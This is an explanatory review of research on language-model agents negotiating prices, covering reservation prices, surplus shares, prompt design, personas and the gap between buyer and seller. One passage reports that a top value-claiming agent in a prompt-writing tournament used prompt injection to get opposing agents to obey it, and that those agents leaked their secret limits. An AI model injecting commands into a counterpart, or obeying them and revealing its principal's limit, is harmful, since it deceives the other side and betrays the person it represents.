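# Simulated buyer-seller negotiations between language-model agents: roles, private information and utility functions

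## Buyers, sellers and private values: the parts of a simulated negotiation

In a simulated buyer-seller negotiation, two software agents, a buyer and a seller, bargain over a price. At least one of them runs on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The experimenter gives each agent a price limit, which is usually secret. The agents exchange messages and offers until they agree, give up or run out of turns, and the experimenter then uses the limits to work out how well each side did.

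Researchers simulate these negotiations partly because companies have begun to hand real purchasing to language-model agents. Liang and Xu (2026) report in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* that Walmart uses software from the firm Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. Bargaining is also easier to score than most things people do in conversation. The talk can go anywhere, but, as Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, the outcome is a yes or no and, if yes, a single number.

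### A used camera

Suppose a seller will not let a used camera go for less than $60, and a buyer would pay up to $100. They haggle and settle at $85.

The seller's *reservation price*, the least it will accept, is $60, and the buyer's, the most it will pay, is $100. Normally each side knows only its own. The prices from $60 to $100 form the *zone of possible agreement*, in which neither side loses. The width of that zone, $100 − $60 = $40, is the *surplus*, the total gain that a deal creates.

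To say how well each side did, the experimenter needs a *utility function*, a rule that turns an outcome (a price, a delay, no deal) into a number for one agent. The usual rule simply takes the distance between the price and the agent's own limit. With *b* for the buyer's reservation price, *s* for the seller's and *p* for the agreed price:

- buyer's utility = *b* − *p* = 100 − 85 = 15
- seller's utility = *p* − *s* = 85 − 60 = 25

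If they fail to agree, both get 0. If they agree, their utilities sum to (*b* − *p*) + (*p* − *s*) = *b* − *s*, which doesn't depend on the price. The sale therefore creates a surplus of $40 whether the camera goes for $62 or $98, and the price only determines how the buyer and seller divide it. Each side's *surplus share* is the fraction of the surplus it obtains, which here is 25/40, or 62.5%, for the seller and 15/40, or 37.5%, for the buyer. A price of $80 would have split the surplus evenly.

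An agent commits a *violation* when it accepts a price worse than its own reservation price, which gives it a negative utility. If the buyer's agent agrees to $105, for example, its utility is −5 and the seller's is 45. The two utilities still add up to 40, so a researcher who looked only at the total would miss the violation.

If the buyer's limit drops to $50 and the seller's stays at $60, no price suits both. At $55 each side loses $5, and at $60 the seller breaks even and the buyer loses $10. This is a *no-gains case*, an episode in which the buyer's limit lies below the seller's, so that any deal makes at least one side lose. The right result is to walk away, so the *deal rate*, the fraction of negotiations that end in agreement, is hard to interpret on its own. A deal rate of 100% is excellent if every buyer can pay $100, but if every buyer's limit is $50, it means that at least one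 side lost money in every negotiation.

Some experimenters also reduce payoffs for delay by using a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a payoff once for each round after the first, as in Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of alternating offers. With a factor of 0.9 for both sides, a deal at $85 in the third round is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 25 = 20.25 to the seller and 12.15 to the buyer. Each side's share of the total is unchanged, but the delay has reduced the total by $7.60, from $40 to $32.40.

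### What the experimenter has to decide

None of these numbers comes from the language model. The experimenter picks them, along with a good deal else.

An agent's *system prompt*, the instructions that a model receives before the conversation, sets its role, limit and goal. The seller's prompt that Deng and colleagues wrote is a typical example. It first states that the agent wants to sell an item for the highest possible price, then gives the minimum price with a warning that this minimum is absolute. It then requires the agent to write down a strategy before every message and to use a fixed format for the message itself. Other experimenters add a persona or a page of haggling advice.

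Experimenters can set the reservation prices by hand, such as $60 for the seller and $100 for the buyer, or draw them at random from a range. The range determines how often a deal could benefit both agents, and by how much. Experimenters also choose the *information condition*, which is what they tell each agent about the other's reservation price. They might tell the seller of the camera that the buyer's limit is exactly $100, that it is between $80 and $120, or nothing at all. This choice matters because economists have known since the 1980s that private limits can stop people from closing deals that would benefit both sides.

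The utility function may appear in the prompt, in the scoring program and, when a researcher trains a model, as the reward. These versions can differ. *AgenticPay* (Liu, Gu and Song, 2026) instructs both agents to close a deal only when the price seems "reasonably balanced", but its score for the buyer rises with every dollar the buyer saves, so a buyer that followed the instruction exactly would give up points.

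The simulation's designer also has to set the rules of exchange: who opens, whether the sides take turns or name their prices at the same time, when the negotiation ends, and what counts as an offer. The last can be unclear, as when the buyer writes that $85 might be possible with a spare lens thrown in, which may or may not be a bid. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, call this the measurement problem. They avoid it by separating binding offers from ordinary messages, so that a computer can read every price without interpreting prose.

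The choice of opponent also affects the result. In *self-play*, the same model plays both sides. An experimenter can instead pair two different models, or pair the tested model with a scripted trader whose rules are all known. When two language models settle at $85, the price alone doesn't show whether the seller bargained well or the buyer bargained badly. A scripted opponent makes this easier to judge, but it behaves only as its programmer imagined a trader would.

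An agent's average score depends on how the experimenter treats failed negotiations. Suppose one run of the camera negotiation closes at $85 and another ends without a deal. The seller's average utility is 25 if the experimenter counts only deals and 12.50 if the failure counts as zero. Both methods are legitimate, but counting only deals favours an agent that holds out for a high price and often loses the sale.

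### From paid students to language models

Most of this setup is older than language models. The economist Vernon Smith described its central method in a 1976 paper on what Smith called induced value theory. An experimenter studying trade can't observe what a camera is worth to a buyer, so Smith proposed assigning the value and backing it with money. If the experimenter promises to redeem the camera for $100, a student who buys it for $85 takes home $15 in cash. As long as students prefer more money to less, the experimenter knows their reservation prices.

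Simulations with language models use the same device without paying cash. The $100 is only a sentence in the agent's prompt, unless the researcher also trains the model on its payoffs. This leaves open whether the agent will treat the figure as a hard limit, a target or a loose suggestion, which was not in doubt for Smith's paid participants.

Computer scientists have used utility functions defined in advance to score contests such as the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), which began in 2010. The competing programs bargain over several issues at once, such as price, delivery date and warranty. Automated negotiators of that period exchanged structured bids. They did not use language, as Bergemann and colleagues note in their survey of the field.

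Dialogue datasets brought conversation into simulated negotiation. For *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues used the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk to collect a large set of negotiations between people over how to divide a bundle of items. They trained dialogue agents on these conversations end to end, so a single system learned both what to propose and how to phrase it. They trained the agents to maximise their own goals as well as to produce likely-sounding replies. He He, Derek Chen and colleagues separated proposing from phrasing in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (2018). One component of their system chooses the move, such as a counteroffer of $85, and another puts it into words. The paper also introduced CraigslistBargain, a dataset of haggling over second-hand listings.

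Large language models made the training step optional, since a prompt was enough to start a negotiation. Yao Fu and colleagues (2023) had models play buyer and seller against each other while a third model acted as critic. They added the critic's suggestions and the earlier games to one player's prompt before the next round. In 2024 Federico Bianchi and colleagues published NegotiationArena, a platform for testing models across several kinds of negotiation, and Tian Xia and colleagues built a bargaining benchmark from the price histories of Amazon products.

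Deng and colleagues used the setup closest to the camera example. They had two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra bargain over one item, with exactly the utilities given above. An agent could make an offer, accept, reject, counter or end the conversation, and the program deleted the agent's written strategy before passing its message on. In some runs an agent also received the other's limit. The researchers expressed patience in words, such as by telling an agent that it was busy and wanted to close quickly, and afterwards estimated each agent's effective discount factor from the prices.

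### Five simulations from 2026

By 2026 researchers were running thousands of such negotiations. Five studies from that year start with roughly the same scenario but set it up quite differently. None of the models they tested is among the strongest as of December 2026.

Bergemann and colleagues, mostly at Yale, ran the most straightforward tournament. Five models (DeepSeek-V3-0324, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3) each played buyer and seller against every model, including themselves, for a total of 25 pairings. Every pairing negotiated over the same 600 listings, 400 with a gain from trade and 200 without, which gave 15,000 negotiations. The products come from CraigslistBargain and from Amazon price records. The seller posts a listing price and the buyer responds. From then on, both act through tool calls, which are short structured commands that the simulation program executes.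 Agents use them to make an offer, answer one, send a message or quit. The researchers also trained two smaller Qwen3 models in the same environment.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) studies honesty by varying what each side knows. The agents trade rice, salt, soap and other cheap goods. Each model completes 320 negotiations, with eight trials for each combination of ten products and four information conditions. The five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and the small Qwen3.5-9B, each negotiate against a copy of themselves. Both agents name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint. A bid of $90 and an ask of $80 would sell the camera for $85. The reservation prices always allow a trade that benefits both sides, so the design cannot test whether a model would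 walk away when no such trade exists. GPT-5.2 also reads the transcripts and rates how honest the informed agents were and how readily the uninformed ones believed them.

*AgenticPay*, from Berkeley, covers a wider range of negotiations but has less data on each. Liu and colleagues wrote 111 tasks, with goods ranging from a used smartphone to a whole business. They ran each task once per model with Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. Many of the tasks involve several buyers, sellers or products. Only 13 have one of each, as in the camera example, so each model's result for that case comes from 13 conversations. Every message must contain exactly one price in a marked format, which a program extracts.

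Liang and Xu, at the University of Connecticut, replaced the camera with a supply contract. Buyer and seller negotiate over a quantity and a total payment. Both know that a unit costs the seller 30 to make and retails for 60. The seller does not know whether the buyer faces high demand (80 units on average) or low demand (40 on average), and the prompt says the two are equally likely. Like a reservation price, this hidden demand limits what the buyer can pay without expecting a loss. For example, suppose the order is 60 units for a payment of 2,500, and demand is normally distributed with the study's standard deviation of 10. A high-demand buyer expects to sell nearly all 60 units, for revenue of about 3,595 and a profit of about 1,095. A low-demand buyer expects to sell about 40, for revenue of about 2,395 and a loss of about 105. The seller earns 2,500 − 1,800 = 700 in both cases, so it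 would like either type of buyer to accept.

Their nine models come in three grades from each of three companies:

- OpenAI: GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini
- Google: Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash
- Alibaba: Qwen3-Max, Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-14B

Of the 9,840 negotiations, 2,160 were self-play, 1,440 were between the top models of different companies, 480 were between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, and 5,760 used seven variations on the design, including one without conversation and one without discounting.

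*TERMS-Bench*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), most of them at Stanford, tested 13 language models against a scripted trader. Each model faced the same 1,800 episodes, half as buyer and half as seller. The models range from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and include Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and several other Chinese models. The scripted opponent has three hidden traits: a reservation price, a degree of urgency and a stance that is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. Formulas with a random element decide its prices and when it accepts or leaves. GPT-5.2 only puts those decisions into words and cannot change them. The episodes combine three kinds of situation (an ordinary overlap between the two sides' price limits, an overlap with an unusually hurried opponent, and a case with no gains from trade) with six styles of opponent, with 100 episodes for each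 combination. Because the experimenters know the opponent's formulas, they can also compute how well a near-ideal bargainer would have done against it.

| Study | Private numbers | What each side knows | Moves | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergemann and colleagues | One random limit per side | Own limit; past market prices on request | Formal offers and replies; separate messages | Acceptance, quitting or 10 rounds |
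| Miceli-Barone and colleagues | One random limit per side, always with a gain | Four conditions, from both limits to own limit plus a range | Simultaneous prices, each with a message | Bid reaches ask, or 6 rounds |
| Liu and colleagues | Top and bottom price for each task | Own limit and product details | Alternating messages with one marked price | Matching prices and a set phrase, or 20 rounds |
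| Liang and Xu | Buyer's demand, high or low | Everything else, including both discount factors | Alternating contract offers, usually with messages | Acceptance or 10 rounds |
| Zhang and colleagues | A limit per side; the script's urgency and stance | Own limit and the permitted price range | Offer, accept or reject, with a message | Acceptance, walking away or a round limit |

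## Assigning the roles: prompts, personas and the gap between buyer and seller

The system prompt assigns a general-purpose language model the role of buyer or seller. Some experimenters write a few plain lines, others write several pages of coaching, and some describe the two roles in different terms. Many studies find that one role does better than the other, and the prompt's wording is one of several possible reasons.

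### A role prompt line by line

Liu and colleagues print both of AgenticPay's prompts in full. The buyer's prompt first tells the model that it is a polite and strategic buyer who wants the best price within its budget. The simulation program then fills in the product, the market conditions and the conversation so far. The secret limit follows, which for the camera would be a top price of $100, along with an instruction in capital letters never to reveal it to the seller.

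Every message must contain a single marked price and stay within 150 words, and the price must be the total for the whole order. Liu and colleagues illustrate the last rule with 10,000 units at $0.40 each, which the buyer should enter as $4,000. This precaution is sensible because in Liang and Xu's supply-contract simulation, GPT-4o-mini entered a unit price as the total payment in four contracts, and the researchers had to rescale them. The buyer's last instruction is to settle only when the price seems "reasonably balanced", and to announce the agreement with a set phrase.

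The prompt contains no utility formula and does not state outright that the buyer must refuse a price above $100, so the model has to infer this from the words "top price" and "within your budget".

Liu and colleagues reuse most of this text for the seller, with some changes:

| Part of the prompt | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| Character | Polite, strategic | Professional, friendly |
| Goal | The best price within the budget | Maximum profit "while being reasonable", and a deal that benefits both parties |
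| Private numbers | Top price | Opening asking price and minimum price |
| User's preferences | A separate field | None |
| When to settle | At a reasonably balanced price | At a reasonably balanced price |

These differences should have opposite effects. The wish for a deal that benefits both parties should make the seller more willing to concede than the buyer, whose prompt has no such line. The asking price should make the seller less willing, because it provides a high starting number and the buyer gets no matching low one. Both differences apply in every run, so the results can't show how much each contributes.

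The instruction about a balanced price is also hard to follow, because neither agent knows the other's limit and so neither can tell which price would split the surplus evenly. They can see each other's offers, and in the dialogues that Liu and colleagues print, they tend to settle near the midpoint. A Gemini 3 Flash buyer bid $490 for a used phone, the seller asked $510, and they closed at $500. A Claude buyer and seller who had reached $740 and $760 for a beach rental closed at $750. If agents treat the midpoint between two offers as the fair price, the side that starts with the more extreme offer gets the better deal.

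Bergemann and colleagues leave less for the model to infer. Their prompt defines the agent's limit and utility formula as named variables, forbids any deal with negative utility, and requires a four-step check before every decision: identify, recall, calculate, decide. A camera buyer offered a price of $105 would have to compute 100 − 105 = −5 and refuse. The prompt also gives expert advice on haggling. The agent should open with an ambitious and precise number, make each concession smaller than the last to suggest it is nearing its limit, explore extras such as bonuses and bundles, and be ready to walk away.

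When the buyer's and seller's limits overlapped, every model in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament accepted a price beyond its own limit in fewer than 1% of negotiations. The compulsory check may explain this, but the tournament had no runs without it. All five models also received the same advice to open aggressively, so the differences between them partly reflect how far each one took it. Liang and Xu avoided this by disclosing the payoff formulas and the odds but giving no strategy or profit target, so their results describe uncoached models.

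Prompts also differ in what they allow the agents to discuss. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), each agent represents a named user, and its prompt forbids it to raise any condition outside a fixed list of negotiable terms. Bergemann and colleagues encourage bonuses and bundles, but their utility function counts only the price. If a camera seller keeps the price at $85 by offering a free lens instead of a discount, and the buyer accepts, the lens doesn't lower the seller's score or raise the buyer's.

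Both prompts give the model space to reason privately before it writes to anyone else. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, every answer has separate sections for private reasoning, the chosen action and the text that the reader will see, with a warning never to copy the reasoning into that text. Without a private section, a model working out whether $85 is acceptable would have to mention its limit in the message itself.

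### Personas

A persona is a short character description that the experimenter adds to the role. Liu and colleagues wrote three for the buyer and three for the seller, and had Claude Opus 4.5 negotiate over a single product with every combination. The table gives their overall score, which is highest when the two sides split the surplus evenly and settle quickly.

| Seller | Budget-conscious buyer | Bargain-hunting buyer | Busy professional buyer |
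|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 90.2 | 86.4 | 65.9 |
| Professional | 87.6 | 86.4 | 55.2 |
| Aggressive | 92.7 | 78.8 | 44.1 |

The busy professional has the lowest score against every seller. A low score means the deal was lopsided in either side's favor, but Liu and colleagues attribute these scores to the buyer conceding too early. Under their formula, a third-round deal in which one side takes the entire surplus scores 44.1, which is exactly the average for the busy buyer against the aggressive seller. A mixture of outcomes could produce the same average, but the simplest explanation is that the busy buyer paid close to its limit.

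The effect of the seller's manner depends on the buyer. An aggressive seller produced the most balanced deals with the budget-conscious buyer and the least balanced with the busy one, so a researcher who tested seller personas against only one type of buyer could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

The busy buyer probably didn't do badly, either. Someone who is short of time may gladly pay $95 for the camera to finish quickly, and an agent that does so for them has followed its instructions. The score deducts only 1% for each round of delay, so the busy buyer gets little credit for saving time. Deng and colleagues used much the same description to make an agent impatient. A persona can change what an agent wants as well as how it talks, and unless the experimenter changes the utility function to match, acting on the new preference will count as a mistake in the score.

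### What changes when other people write the prompt

In all the simulations described so far, the researchers wrote the prompts. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) instead recruited people through LinkedIn and negotiation courses, had each of them write a prompt, and entered the resulting agents in a tournament in which every agent met every other. The first version of the paper covers 253 participants and about 120,000 negotiations. Liang and Xu give the later total as 182,812 negotiations, with prompts from 286 people. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so they differed only in their prompts.

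The agents negotiated the price of a chair, as well as a rental contract and a job offer that each involved several issues at once. After each negotiation, the opposing agent filled in a questionnaire about its impression of its counterpart. GPT-4.5 rated every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance, and the researchers compared these ratings with the results.

Agents with warm prompts closed significantly more deals, both over the chair and in the other negotiations. In the deals they closed, they claimed less for themselves, while dominant agents claimed more. In the negotiations over several issues, warm agents still earned more points overall because the extra deals outweighed the worse terms. For the chair, Vaccaro and colleagues report better impressions but no such overall gain. Jared Curhan, a co-author, told MIT Sloan that the success of warm agents was the most striking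 result. This result is a correlation, because the researchers did not vary the warmth of a single prompt. The people who wrote warm prompts may also have written better ones in other respects.

The agent that claimed the most value answered poor offers by asking how it was supposed to accept them, a sales technique, and also used *prompt injection*, which means putting commands in a message in the hope that the other model will follow them. The opposing agents revealed their bargaining positions, so an instruction to keep the limit secret was not reliable, at least with GPT-4o-mini. They also rated this agent among the worst 4% for the impression it made, so it did not win the overall prize. The winner on the combined measures was instructed to analyse its role, the item, the price range and the other party before negotiating, and to keep the other agent from extracting that analysis. It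 reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed.

Vaccaro and colleagues also resampled results from a preliminary round to estimate how many negotiations it takes to rank prompts. They found that 100 to 200 per agent were usually enough for the same prompt to come first at least 95% of the time. AgenticPay bases each model's result on 13 one-on-one conversations, which is very few by that standard.

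In *Agentic Interactions*, Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra (2025) had participants write instructions for buyer and seller agents, and compared the agents' outcomes with those of people negotiating for themselves in the same market. The agents' outcomes were, if anything, more dispersed, according to the abstract of a talk by Imas. The prompt writer's gender and personality helped to explain how well the agent did, although the agent had no information about either, and some of these effects were the reverse of those between human negotiators. The researchers call the ability to get an agent to pursue one's own objective *machine fluency*, and they found that people differ considerably in it.

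Notes on Imas's talk *Agentic Interactions* describe what separated good prompts from bad when participants traded cars. The bad prompts set strict boundaries, such as a minimum or maximum price, while the good ones gave rich instructions. These are a listener's notes, so they deserve some caution, but they suggest that a model may perform below its best when its prompt contains little besides a price limit. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to trade, at what prices and in what style, and the organisers based each agent's prompt on the answers instead of having employees write their own.

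### How large the gap between buyer and seller is

The tournament by Bergemann and colleagues has the clearest figures because every model played both roles. The table shows each model's share of the surplus in each role when the two sides' limits overlapped and they agreed, and how many percentage points that share was from the five-model average. On average, sellers took 62.9% of the surplus and buyers 37.1%.

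| Model | Share as buyer | Against the average buyer | Share as seller | Against the average seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | +10.1 | 77.0% | +14.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | +7.8 | 72.6% | +9.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 35.1% | −2.0 | 49.6% | −13.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | −3.0 | 57.7% | −5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | −12.8 | 57.6% | −5.3 |

Every model did better as a seller than as a buyer, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was a very poor buyer. The size of the seller's advantage varied widely when a model negotiated with a copy of itself. The seller got 51.5% of the surplus with DeepSeek-V3 and 67.7% with o3. Bergemann and colleagues treat the DeepSeek result as the baseline for the seller's advantage and conclude that o3's strategy greatly increases it.

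The averages suggest otherwise. One can estimate the seller's share in any pairing by starting from 62.9%, adding the selling model's difference from the average seller and subtracting the buying model's difference from the average buyer. For o3 against itself, this gives 62.9 + 14.1 − 10.1 = 66.9%, and the actual share was 67.7%. For DeepSeek against itself, it gives 62.9 − 13.3 + 2.0 = 51.6%, and the actual share was 51.5%. The method also works between different models, such as o3 selling to Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the estimate is 89.8% and the actual share was 88.4%.

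On this account, o3's self-play is fairly ordinary, since o3 is strong in both roles and the two strengths largely cancel. DeepSeek is the exception because it is an average buyer and a weak seller, and that weakness happens to offset the seller role's advantage. An even split in self-play therefore doesn't show that a simulation treats the two roles equally.

Sellers also came out ahead in AgenticPay when different models played each other. The scores run to 100 for each role:

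| Model | Score as seller | Score as buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6 | 57.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.5 | 56.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.7 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.4 | 39.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.2 | 52.7 |

The scores understate the gap, because up to 45 of the 100 points reward the agent just for closing a deal. If Claude closed its deals in the fourth round, which is near its usual pace, its scores correspond to about 75% of the surplus as a seller and 26% as a buyer. Qwen3-14B, a small model, sold about as well as the three large ones but bought far worse, which suggests that selling in this simulation takes little skill. These figures are rough, though, because the sample may be small. The two small models each closed seven in eight of their negotiations (87.5%) and the others closed all of them, which is consistent with as few as eight negotiations per model.

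In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) found that whether the buyer or the seller earns more can depend on the gap between their limits. They reran the NegotiationArena games of Bianchi and colleagues with newer models: Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model played 120 games in each role, with a seller's limit of 40 and a buyer's limit of 60 in an invented currency. Claude was the second-best seller but a poor buyer, while Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents in both roles. They then had Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro each play against itself while they widened the gap from 10 to 90. The seller earned more when the gap was small and the buyer earned more when it was large. The advantage switched at a gap of about 50 for Claude and about 65 for Gemini.

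Ríos and colleagues suggest that each model values the item differently in the seller's role and so resists up to a different point. A simpler reason may be that a seller who doesn't know the buyer's limit can't raise its price when that limit goes up. Suppose a seller with a limit of 40 settles at 55 whoever the buyer is. It earns 15 of the available 20 against a buyer with a limit of 60, but only 15 of 90 against a buyer with a limit of 130. If the researchers widened the distance between the limits by raising the buyer's, the advantage would shift to the buyer even though neither side had changed its behaviour.

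Hasija and Castillo (2025), as Liang and Xu summarise their work, found that buyer agents outperformed supplier agents through anchoring. In Liang and Xu's self-play negotiations, buyers took 53.5% of the surplus on average, although the figure varied widely between providers. The buyer was the less patient side in two of the four settings and the seller in only one. Because impatience normally costs an agent money, this makes the buyers' small lead more notable.

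### Opening offers and anchoring

*Anchoring* is the tendency of the first number in a negotiation to pull the final price towards it. The psychologists Adam Galinsky and Thomas Mussweiler documented it in human negotiators in 2001. If language models are also prone to it, a rule that lets the seller name the first price could explain much of the seller's advantage.

Ríos and colleagues tested whether the opening offer predicts the final price in 100 self-play games each with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They drew the seller's limit between 20 and 40 and the buyer's between 60 and 80, and expressed both prices as positions between the two limits, with 0 at the seller's and 1 at the buyer's. The rank correlation between the two positions was 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini, where 1 would mean that both measures put the games in exactly the same order. The correlation stayed high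 when they changed the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's output is.

They also noticed that the sellers' opening offers clustered on round numbers, especially 50, whatever the seller's limit was. This weakens the case for anchoring. A seller might, for example, always open at 50 and settle at 48. With limits of 20 and 60, the opening is at position 0.75 and the final price at 0.70. With limits of 40 and 80, they are at 0.25 and 0.20. The two positions would be highly correlated because both depend on the same limits, even though the opening offer never varied and so couldn't have caused the change in the final position. To find out whether a higher opening raises the price, an experimenter would have to set the opening at random and leave the rest of the negotiation to the models.

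Liang and Xu's results are another reason for caution. When the buyer opened, the payment in its first offer correlated at 0.86 with the payment in the final contract. Yet buyers took only slightly more of the surplus when they opened (54.1%) than when the seller did (52.8%). These findings are compatible because a buyer with high demand begins by proposing a large order and ends up with one, whether or not its first offer influenced the seller.

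Bergemann and colleagues offer the best evidence that sellers earn more by opening high, though they again compared models rather than experimentally varying the opening price. As a seller, o3 opened at an average of 3.04 times its limit, while the other four models averaged between 1.97 and 2.14 times theirs. In the camera example, where the seller's limit is $60, that means asking about $182 instead of about $120.

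Despite its high opening price, o3 closed 95.6% of its sales when the limits overlapped, the highest rate of any seller. It did this by lowering its price quickly, giving up an average of 55% of the distance between its current price and its limit in each round, more than any other seller. At that rate, a price of $182 falls to $115 and then to $85. Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded 43% per round, which takes a price of $120 to $94 and then to $80. After two concessions, o3 is still asking for more because it started so much higher.

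Gemini 2.5 Pro nonetheless took 72.6% of the surplus as a seller, not far behind o3, although its opening offer was much like those of the weaker models. Its slow concessions partly made up for the weaker opening, but they also left it with the lowest closing rate among the sellers, 91.7%. The buyers' first bids were all similar, between 34% and 40% below the asking price for all five models, but their surplus shares ranged from 24.3% to 47.2%, so most of the difference between good and bad buyers must have arisen later. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest buyer, gave up 67% of its remaining room in each round, while o3 gave up 47%.

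### Separating the causes

A seller might do better because it names the first price, its prompt is more favourable, the experimenter set the limits in its favour, or models are better at selling. The four simulations with figures for both roles combine these factors in different ways.

| Study | Who names the first price | Role prompts | Who takes more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergemann and colleagues | Seller, as a listing price | One template for both roles | Seller, about 63% |
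| Liu and colleagues | Buyer in the printed dialogues, but the seller's prompt sets an asking price | Different goals and numbers | Seller |
| Ríos and colleagues | Seller | Those of the original NegotiationArena | Seller when the limits are close, buyer when they are far apart |
| Liang and Xu | Each side in half the runs | Matching structure | Buyer, 53.5% |

Speaking first is unlikely to explain the gap between buyer and seller in AgenticPay, since the buyer makes the opening bid there. The seller's ready-made asking price is a more likely cause. But the studies differ in so many other ways that comparing them can only suggest a cause. To establish one, an experimenter has to change one factor at a time within a single simulation.

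Swapping the roles separates a model's strength from the advantage of its role. Liang and Xu did this with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini took 54.3% of the surplus as the buyer. When GPT-5.2 was the buyer, it took 43.0%, which left 57.0% for Gemini, so Gemini was the stronger bargainer in both roles. The two buyer shares average 48.7%, so the role itself made almost no difference for this pair. For Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, the buyer took 79.0% in one assignment and 61.2% in the other. The average is 70.1%, a large advantage for the buyer under the same prompts and rules. The advantage of a role can thus depend on which models are paired, and results from a single pair may not hold for others.

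Swapping the models between roles doesn't show why one role is better. If the seller always opens, as in the simulations of Bergemann and of Ríos and their colleagues, the model that becomes the seller also gets the first move. To separate the two, the experimenter can *alternate the opener*, letting the buyer begin in half the runs while keeping the roles, limits and prompts the same. If the seller's lead came from the first move, it should shrink or reverse in those runs. The first move mattered little in Liang and Xu's simulation, where the difference was about one percentage point. It might matter more where the first price is a public listing, because the buyer could take it as information about what the item is worth.

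*Mirrored prompts* control for differences in wording. The experimenter writes one text for both roles and changes only the words that must differ, so "as far below $100 as possible" for the buyer becomes "as far above $60 as possible" for the seller. In AgenticPay, mirroring would give both sides the same goal and either remove the seller's asking price or give the buyer a corresponding opening bid. Comparing the original and mirrored versions would show how much of the gap between buyer and seller came from the prompt text.

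Even then the words "buyer" and "seller" remain, and both are common in the models' training data. Liu and colleagues suggest that this data contains more persuasive sales talk than advice on purchasing. To test this, an experimenter would have to remove the roles, since any instructions for a buyer and a seller would still carry the same associations. The experimenter could call the agents A and B and have them divide a sum of money with the same limits and payoffs. If the gap disappeared, the models' associations with buying and selling would be the likely cause.

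The limits need similar treatment, because an experimenter can favour one side without intending to. Bergemann and colleagues, for example, draw every seller's limit at least 10% below the lowest past market price. Private information can also favour one side. Liang and Xu's comparison is the best controlled of the four, because they alternated which side opened, matched the prompts and swapped the models between roles. But only their buyer knows the level of demand, so its small lead may come from that extra information.

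## Drawing the private values: costs, budgets and the room for a deal

The camera seller's $60 limit could be what the seller paid, what a dealer would pay for the camera, or a number the experimenter drew at random. An agent can bargain without knowing which, but whether a price is good for the person behind the agent depends on what the limit represents. How the limit is drawn also affects how much room there is for a deal.

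### What the limit stands for

Miceli-Barone and colleagues set each side's limit by the price it could get elsewhere. In their example, the buyer can buy a bag of rice on the open market for $2 and the seller can sell one for $1. The buyer's utility is the money it saves by buying from this seller instead.

A price limit can also be calculated from a business's resale value and costs. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, extends TERMS-Bench to a merchant that buys goods to resell. If it buys *n* units at price *p*, its profit is *n*(*v* − *p* − *c*) − *h*, where *v* is the resale value per unit, *c* the fulfilment cost per unit and *h* a fixed overhead. Walking away earns the merchant *o*, so the most it should pay per unit is *v* − *c* − (*h* + *o*)/*n*. For ten units that resell at $60 each, with a fulfilment cost of $10 per unit, $50 of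 overhead and nothing to gain from walking away, the limit is 60 − 10 − 5 = $45. For a single unit the limit is zero, because the full $50 of overhead falls on that unit.

A budget limits what the buyer can spend, which may have little to do with what the item is worth. Suppose someone gives an agent $120 to buy a camera that every shop sells for $100. If the agent pays $110, it stays within budget but overpays by $10. A scoring program that treated the $120 as the reservation price would record this as a $10 gain. A budget can also be lower than the buyer's valuation. Someone who values the camera at $150 but has only $80 can't pay $90, even though that would be a bargain. A buyer's reservation price is therefore the lowest of its valuation, its budget and the price it would pay elsewhere.

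### Buyers with budgets

For the simulation in *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected the retail prices of 100 real products (vehicles, electronics and real estate) and had GPT-4o estimate a wholesale price for each. Both agents see the retail price. The seller also knows the wholesale price and must not sell below it, and the buyer has a budget that it must not exceed. Nine models, all well behind the best of December 2026, played both roles against every model, including themselves. Each pairing negotiated over 50 of the products, five times per product, with a different buyer budget each time.

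The Toyota Camry in the dataset has a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated wholesale price of $21,596, which gives these budgets:

| Budget level | Rule | Budget for the Camry | Budget minus wholesale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1.2 × retail | $32,394 | $10,798 |
| Retail | Retail | $26,995 | $5,399 |
| Mid | Halfway between wholesale and retail | $24,296 | $2,700 |
| Wholesale | Wholesale | $21,596 | $0 |
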